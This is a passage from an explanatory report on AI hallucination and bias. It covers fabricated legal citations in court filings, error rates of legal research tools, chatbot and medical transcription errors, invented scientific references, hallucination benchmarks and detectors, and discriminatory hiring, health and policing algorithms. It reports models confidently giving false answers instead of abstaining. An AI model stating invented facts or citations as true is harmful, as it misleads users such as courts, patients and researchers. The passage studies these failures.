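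In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue a case against a boy over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record cited a 2024 judgment called *R v J* three times. The boy's lawyers received the record in October and found that no such judgment existed. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 2009.

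The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but let the prosecution continue. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether the legal principles in her record were wrong, whatever their supposed source, and concluded that they were not. Her employer, the Crown Prosecution Service, had already admitted in July 2026 to citing invented cases in an extradition appeal. After the second case, it carried out an internal review and reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес.

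Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. Such reliance is harder to establish than an invented citation, because anyone can look up a case name but may not be able to tell from a fluent award how much of it the arbitrator wrote.

### Fake cases, false quotations and misread judgments

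Charlotin's database distinguishes three main kinds of false legal material. A fabricated case does not exist. A false quotation is text attributed to a real case that does not contain it. A misrepresented case is real but does not support the point the lawyer cites it for. One filing can contain all three. The entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

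The three kinds of error differ most in how much work it takes to find them. A search for the name exposes a fabricated case in seconds. Finding a false quotation requires opening the judgment and searching for the words. Finding a misrepresentation requires reading and understanding the judgment, so courts probably miss more of these than of the other two.

In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer whose brief quoted words that were not in the judgments it cited. After learning of the error, he filed a new version without quotation marks, but it still misdescribed the judgments. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

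### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started his database in April 2025. By late December it contained 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,455 by mid-May 2026. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, counted 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. By 23 November there were 2,334.

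The total more than tripled in eleven months, but new cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives Charlotin's figures as 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. These add up to 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 over roughly the same period. Much of the difference is probably older decisions that Charlotin found late. If so, the figures for the latest quarters will also rise as he finds more decisions, and the true decline is smaller than it looks.

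Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinated filings a major problem. Lee is less reassured. In February 2025 he knew of only two or three British cases and expected the technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but he writes that he was wrong.

Neither list can settle the matter, because each records only detected cases and not how often people used AI. Rising use alone would produce more cases even if the tools were no worse. Use has risen. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. A falling count despite rising use suggests that the error rate per filing has dropped, but the count would also fall if judges stopped writing about a familiar problem or if the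 errors shifted from fake cases to misread ones.

Lee also warns that an entry on his list does not prove that anyone used AI, since some entries are only suspicions. Other cases can go uncounted, because many lower courts do not publish their decisions and neither list includes false citations that nobody checks.

### Research tools that look up the law

One remedy is retrieval. Before answering a question, the system searches a database for passages that seem relevant and gives them to the language model along with the question.

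Companies sold legal research tools of this kind as a cure for hallucination, and one promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions in *Hallucination-Free?*, which appeared in a law journal in 2025. They published the questions before running them, so they could not choose the ones that made the tools look bad. The questions included bar exam problems, points on which courts disagree, simple facts about cases, and questions that rested on a false premise.

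They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. The last column of the table excludes incomplete answers and is calculated from the other figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
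| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. It searched articles by the company's own lawyers rather than the judgments themselves. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, about 350 words on average against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers contain more claims that could be false.

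Retrieval failed in several ways. The search step looks for similar text, which may come from the wrong court or from a decision that a later court has overruled. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the search matched the name "Luther".

A model can misread a document even when it has the right one. Westlaw's tool described several judgments as holding the opposite of what the court had decided. In another answer, it attributed a defendant's statement to the court that was only reporting it. An answer from Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the judgment that had struck the law down. A quick check of the case name will not catch these misrepresentations, and a link to a genuine judgment may even make a reader less suspicious.

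Magesh and colleagues measured these error rates of 17% to 33% between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the products on sale in late 2026, whose underlying models are much better. Some of the causes of error will outlast those models, though. There may be no document that answers a novel legal question, and a search can still return an overruled case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, decided by a US appeals court that year, as an example from practice.

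### A bereavement fare

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He flew and then applied, but the airline refused because it did not give the discount after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

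In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for false information that its chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer has no reason to trust one part of it less than another. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

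The airline's chatbot may have been an older program with a badly written reply, although people often cite the case as an example of hallucination by a language model. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The ruling still matters for language models because the tribunal based it on the customer's reasonable reliance, not on the technology.

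### News

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

The 45% figure includes problems other than false statements, though it is often quoted as the share of answers that were false. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Some of these were outdated rather than invented, as when an assistant named Francis as the current pope after his death. The study measured the quality of answers and did not track what readers believed or did afterwards.

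Some websites also publish invented material as news. In a June 2026 complaint on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent experts from the group within two months. The group discovered this because it knows its own staff, knowledge that ordinary readers don't have.

### Medicine

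Hospitals use speech recognition to write up conversations between doctors and patients. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (*Careless Whisper*, 2024) ran recordings of people with and without a language disorder through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In 38% of those, the invented text was potentially harmful, for instance because it described violence. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused for longer, so patients who speak this way are at higher risk.

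The recordings did not come from medical appointments, but the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a tool built on Whisper. The tool deleted the original audio, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the notes had nothing to check it against.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied a later step, in which a language model turns the transcript of a consultation into a clinical note. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and judged 1.47% to be hallucinated, which is about one sentence in every two or three notes if each note has 30 sentences. They considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The models left out important information more than twice as often as they made something up. This was an experiment, so no patient was harmed.

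*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, then arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning and stayed for three weeks.

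His doctors never saw the conversation. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, its reply suggested bromide as a substitute for chloride and included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the original answer may have been true in one context but dangerous in another. A test that only checks facts could miss this kind of error.

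### References to papers that do not exist

Early evidence of invented references in science came from small searches. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported 100 invented references in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found about 300 papers with such references at conferences on language processing. AI researchers use language models heavily, so these counts might not be typical of science as a whole.

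Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large publication databases, corrected titles that their software had misread, and looked up those still unmatched in Google Scholar. Even before ChatGPT, some titles could not be found because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier failure rate as hallucinated. This method estimates how many references are invented but cannot show which ones.

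The failure rate was steady until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references were hallucinated on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central's medical journals, 0.39% on arXiv (mathematics, physics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in these four collections for 2025 alone.

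Unlike the court lists, this study compares invented references with all references. It still cannot give an error rate for AI, because nobody knows how many of the genuine references also came from a language model. The evidence linking the invented references to AI is circumstantial but strong. Papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references, and so did fields where such writing was more common. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers when nobody asked for any, which supports the idea that authors ask for references and paste in the results.

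Most of the rise in invented references came from papers that mixed one or a few with many real ones, rather than from a few careless authors. Reviewers find these isolated inventions hard to spot. The researchers who wrote such papers tended to have published less before, and many worked alone or in small teams. When an invented reference named a real scientist, that person was usually more prominent than the scientists in comparable genuine references, so the errors give extra credit to people who already have plenty.

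Checks before publication stop few of these references. Moderators at arXiv reject papers with invented references more often than others, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references get through. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing. Google Scholar then lists some of the made-up titles because published papers cite them. A careful author who looks one up there may take the entry as evidence that the paper exists.

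## How are hallucinations measured and detected?

Lists of court cases and invented references count false statements after publication but do not record how many true ones the same models produced. A test supplies the missing total by asking every model the same questions and grading all the answers. The results show that how much a model knows is largely separate from how readily it guesses, so no single score describes both. Detectors flag particular answers as probably false when there is no answer key. Several do clearly better than chance on some tasks, but most detectors look for signs of uncertainty, which some false answers do not show.

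### Knowing more and guessing less

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent drew the original questions from authoritative sources, removed or reworded ambiguous ones, and kept those that were hard for models from many companies. For example, a vague question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law became one about a 2020 Privy Council decision.

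The model has no documents or search tool and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to be given in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without a table, the question counts as not attempted.

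If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score has an error penalty of 1, like one of the marking schemes in the SimpleQA experiment described earlier. The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

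Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, the setting that allows it the most reasoning, leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%. Even the most accurate model on the benchmark therefore tends to give a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

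GPT-6.2 Astra also combines high accuracy with a high hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy, and its hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59% in November. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have much lower rates of 4%. They gave wrong answers to about four of every 100 questions they didn't answer correctly.

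The next lowest rate is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters. A model can easily get a low rate by declining to answer. One that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, and that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

The models of November 2025 show more clearly that how much a model knows is separate from how often it guesses. The accuracy figures and hallucination rates below come from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

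| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 31% | about 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |

GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions right as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score. Grok 4 and GPT-5 got equally many questions right, and the ten-point gap in their net scores comes entirely from guessing.

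A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more, and this matters more as models improve. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the right answer to every question that it now declines or gets only partly right. Its accuracy would rise to 88% and it would state no more falsehoods than before, but its hallucination rate would jump to 100%, because the rate's denominator includes only questions not answered correctly, and all of those would now be wrong answers. Its score on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index would also suffer. The index awards up to 10 points for accuracy on this test and up to 5 for the absence of hallucination, and Fable 5.2 would fall from about 10 of those 15 points to 8.8. For a very knowledgeable model, the share of all questions answered wrongly is a better guide than the hallucination rate.

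### Comparing scores fairly

Version 1.1 replaced the original 6,000-question test, v1, in October 2026. Artificial Analysis removed questions that models had largely mastered, along with 600 that it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. These changes alone lower most models' scores, and the company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Comparing hallucination rates from different versions of a benchmark can mislead. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. That comparison is fair because both rates come from v1 of the benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% comes from v1.1, so the higher rate is not evidence that OpenAI's models had started to guess more again.

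None of these rates measures how often a chatbot misleads its users. The questions are deliberately hard, and most products can search the web, which should make many of them easy. But ordinary users seldom tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, so a product without search might guess more than the test indicates. A model's own knowledge still matters when it can search, because it needs that knowledge to choose search terms. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a model asked about MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, might look up "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" if it doesn't recognise the abbreviation.

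Some tests are closer to real work. In the company's version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, agents carry out 120 legal tasks using source documents. A panel of three AI judges grades each piece of work, and a single material hallucination reduces a judge's score for the whole task to zero.

### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy detects hallucinations on the assumption that a model that makes up an answer will probably make up a different one next time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. When asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even though only the random numbers used to pick each word had changed.

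Comparing the wording of the answers would not work, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. The method therefore has three steps:

1. Put the question to the model ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over them.

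In the simplest version, the share of answers in a group serves as its probability, and the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2 by meaning, H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. H ranges from 0, when all ten mean the same thing, to about 2.30, when all ten differ. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold and withholds or flags any answer when H is above it. The SimpleQA experiment's two-answer consistency check is a similar but cruder method.

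Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school mathematics. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording. Showing the model alternative answers and some worked examples, then asking whether its own answer was true, scored 0.698.

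Semantic entropy needs no labelled training examples, so it avoids the problem of a new subject differing from the training data. Its score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. However, it requires generating ten more answers to each question and comparing them.

The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a hallucination, although the difference probably wouldn't matter to the person asking.

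Longer texts take more steps to check, because two biographies of the same person may differ just because they cover different parts of the person's life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the results into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, put each question to GPT-4 three more times, and measured how far the new answers agreed with the claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but checking one paragraph takes dozens of queries.

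### Reading the probabilities of words

Evidence that takes less computation to collect is available while the model writes, because many services return the 20 most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats these probabilities as a time series, using how they change over the response instead of only their average.

HALT estimates the probability that an answer contains a hallucination. For each token, it records 20 log-probabilities and adds five summary figures, such as the chosen token's rank and how evenly the probability was spread over the other candidates. A small neural network with 5 million parameters then processes the sequence in both directions and computes the estimate, focusing on the 15% of positions where its internal signal is strongest.

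Unlike semantic entropy, HALT must learn from labelled examples. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 responses from chat, summarisation, question answering and converting data into text. They left six other areas out of the training data to test it on them: world knowledge and five kinds of reasoning, including mathematics and programming.

They scored it by macro-F1. A more common measure, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught, and it can mislead badly. On one of their test sets, 67% of the answers contained hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every answer would be right 67% of the time, catch every hallucination and get an F1 of 0.80. Macro-F1 averages that figure with the F1 for recognising sound answers. This detector never recognises a sound answer, so its second F1 is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.40.

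HALT's macro-F1 was 0.67 over the whole test. Logistic regression on summary statistics for the whole answer reached only 0.43, so much of the information is in the order of the probabilities. On the areas absent from training, HALT's score ranged from 0.77 for world knowledge to 0.48 for programming. A simple entropy measure with no training did better on programming, at 0.67. Shapiro and colleagues used some data from these areas to choose HALT's settings, so the areas were not completely new to the system.

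HALT transfers poorly between models. The score of a version trained on Llama 3.1's probabilities fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when it was applied to Qwen 2.5, not much above the 0.51 of weighted random guessing. Each model therefore needs its own detector. Training one takes minutes on a single graphics processor, and running it doesn't require the model to generate extra answers.

### Reading internal activity

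A developer with access to the model itself can also examine its internal activity, as in the research on "known entity" features. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from this activity whether the model's answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues built one to compare with semantic entropy. They fitted a logistic regression to the model's final internal state for each question, using 400 labelled examples from each set of questions. The probe averaged 0.687 AUROC, and did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Distribution shift therefore affects the detector as well as the model, which is a problem because warnings are most useful on unfamiliar questions.

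Later methods look for other internal signs. TOHA analyses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others, and HaloScope learns from unlabelled answers. Both need only one answer from the model. Shapiro and colleagues compared them with HALT, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, which generates 20 more answers and checks for contradictions. The table gives AUROC on two question-answering tests, CoQA and SQuAD, and on XSum, a news summarisation test. All figures except HALT's come from earlier work by Bazarova and colleagues.

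| Detector | Evidence used | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HALT | Token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| HaloScope | Internal activity | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| TOHA | Internal activity | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The best detector on one test can be mediocre on another, and none does well on summaries. Semantic entropy does much worse on SQuAD here than its original average, which may be partly because Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages on which SQuAD's questions are based. Anyone choosing a detector should try it on their own model and their own kind of question before relying on a published score.

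### Checking claims against a source

All the detectors described so far examine the model that wrote the answer. The alternative is to compare the answer with a document. Lettuce, a text classifier with about 150 million parameters, does this by marking passages in the answer that the document doesn't support. It was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents in which people marked the unsupported passages.

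On RAGTruth's own test questions, Lettuce performs best of the methods Shapiro and colleagues report, with an AUROC of 0.83 and a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.71 and 0.66 for HALT. On FAVA, a set of knowledge questions on which Lettuce was not trained, its macro-F1 fell to 0.40. Its ordinary F1 on FAVA was still 0.81 because it flagged nearly every answer, and 67% of the answers in that set contain hallucinations.

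Source checking depends on having the right document, because it measures faithfulness to that document rather than truth. Finding the document requires a search, which can fail in the same ways as legal research tools. A major advantage of source checking is that it can catch errors even when the model seems confident.

### Errors that look certain

If a model's training text repeats a common misconception, the model may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Semantic entropy is then 0, as it would be for a consistently correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover such errors. Token probabilities can miss them too, because a model that has seen a false statement many times will tend to assign it a high probability.

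The blind spot would matter less if it covered few errors. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors were the main kind in 2024, because a detector designed only for those beat a probe that could in principle catch the others too. This evidence is indirect and comes from small, old models. As developers teach models to abstain when they are unsure, the remaining errors should increasingly be confident ones, so such a detector could become less effective even as the model improves.

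### Different errors under one name

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that researchers have been measuring different things and calling them all hallucination. They examined 91 papers with the word in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

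The detectors above also differ in what they count as a hallucination. Shapiro and colleagues include errors of reasoning, such as a reply that treats a carrot as a fruit and then adds up the fruit wrongly. Lettuce checks for statements that a document doesn't support. AA-Omniscience counts wrong facts recalled from memory. A detector that works well for one kind of error may be useless for another.

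Kim and colleagues propose sorting wrong answers by rephrasing the question about ten times, without adding hints, and varying the instructions. If any version produces the right answer, the error is recoverable, and they call it a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know it was Noah. If no version produces the right answer but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, they classify the response as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses uncertainty, the error is persistent, and they call it a "confabulation".

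Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, an arbitrary error that changes with the random seed. Their sotorasib example would be a semantic illusion under the new scheme, because the model sometimes answers correctly. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the word's meaning varies even within one researcher's publications.

The scheme does show differences that a single error rate hides. Kim and colleagues retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions without documents. When the prompt asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrong answers were persistent errors and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one sentence that allowed the models to say "I don't know" changed these shares to 4% and 32%.

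Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty. Their suspicion scores were highest for answers in the expressed-uncertainty group, where the model had at some point admitted doubt. When the model was not allowed to abstain, these methods missed 34% of persistent errors and 36% of recoverable ones. When it was allowed to abstain, they missed 50% of the persistent errors that remained. This fits the worry about confident errors, but it is not conclusive, because those remaining errors were only 4% of the total and results varied greatly across the seven methods. A persistent error can also be a different wrong answer each time, as when a model invents a new function for a protein at each attempt, and semantic entropy should catch errors of that kind.

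Methods based on the model's internal activity detected persistent errors better than those based on the answer's wording or on agreement between answers. Correcting the errors was harder than detecting them. The seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 2 to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that brought in outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors, which suggests that they often did not supply what the model lacked.

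Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reserving "hallucination" for confident errors and reporting the three groups separately. They also recommend that researchers try rephrasing before adding a search system, and choose a detector to suit the kind of error. Separate reporting seems clearly worthwhile, because without it a detector can score well by flagging answers that already express uncertainty.

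Kim and colleagues' claim that a recoverable error shows accessible knowledge is weaker. The typical recoverable question got a right answer on only about four or five of 30 rephrasings, and some of those answers could have been lucky guesses. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt has about a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts. The researchers checked that the rephrasings gave no hints, but that does not rule out lucky guesses.

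There is also no agreed way to treat hedged answers. If a model says that it isn't sure but the coal coke figure might be 28.0, Kim and colleagues would not call that a hallucination. Under AA-Omniscience's published grading rules, an answer counts as not attempted only if it gives no figure, so the same reply would probably count as wrong.

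## How do automated recommendations come to discriminate?

A recommendation can do harm without containing a false statement. If a program ranks an applicant fourth instead of third, there is no fact to check the ranking against, and the applicant seldom learns how they would have ranked under another name. Researchers understand the general causes of discrimination better than they understand individual cases. A system may discriminate because its designers had it predict a poor proxy for what they cared about, because it learned from people's past decisions, or because its own output shaped the data it learned from. Language models also absorb associations from their training text, and later training can weaken, hide or perhaps reverse them. In most tests of models released since 2024, any racial gap in hiring decisions favours Black applicants, but its size depends heavily on the prompt.

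### Cost in place of illness

Hospitals in the United States use software to select patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, as a proxy for how ill the patient was. But less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients had less access to care.

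Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $10,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, and their care costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly gives the second person a lower score, and a programme that admits everyone with predicted costs above $8,000 leaves that person out. If patients of one race more often live far from a clinic, the result is disparate impact, the US legal term for a markedly worse outcome for one group under a rule that does not mention the group.

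Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, the share would be 46.5% without the disparity. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.

Changing what the model predicts, known as relabelling, also helped, though by less than in the simulation, which could use patients' actual health instead of a prediction. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on the same data to predict different things. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and about 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

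*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional accuracy check would have approved the algorithm despite this problem, because cost is easy to measure. The detailed evidence comes from only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as the 2026 review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasises. But the mechanism is general, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* lists it as "label bias", which means using a biased proxy as the prediction target.

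### Ten years of résumés

Amazon started building programs in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. It trained the programs on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 it realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. Dastin (2018) reported this in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project.

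The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models gave little weight to common technical skills, such as programming languages, because so many applicants listed them. They penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

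Amazon made the programs neutral towards the terms it had found, but it could not rule out that they would sort applicants by sex in other ways. Verbs that men use slightly more often can also indicate an applicant's sex, and a company can hardly delete all of them as it can delete "women's".

The project failed partly because of bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Dastin that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody has shown that a particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

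### Records of where the police went

Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, then send patrols there. The crimes officers find become data for the next prediction. Patrols cannot find crimes in places they do not visit, so the data partly record where the police went. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this feedback can skew the predictions even when officers record crime honestly and accurately.

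Their model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn, with red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day a ball is drawn at random, and its colour determines where the officer goes. The ball then goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. The mix of colours represents the program's estimate of where crime happens.

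If neighbourhoods A and B have the same crime rate, the mix of balls settles at a random value. Starting from one ball of each colour, a final split of 90 to 10 is as likely as an even one. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the program eventually sends all patrols to B, even though an allocation in proportion to crime would give A 47.6% of them.

Reports from residents reduce the error, because they arrive wherever the officer is. With reports included, the long-run share of patrols that A receives is

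x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ)

Here λ is A's true share of crime, and κ is the weight of residents' reports times the sum of the two crime rates, divided by the weight of officers' discoveries times the difference between the rates. The table applies this formula to crime rates of 10% and 11%.

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
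| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 47.6% (the correct share) |

With these numbers, giving even modest weight to reports removes most of the distortion. A program that predicts burglary, which victims usually report, should therefore be much safer than one that predicts drug offences, which mostly come to light when officers look for them. Ensign and colleagues also showed how to prevent runaway feedback by correcting the incident data before they enter the program.

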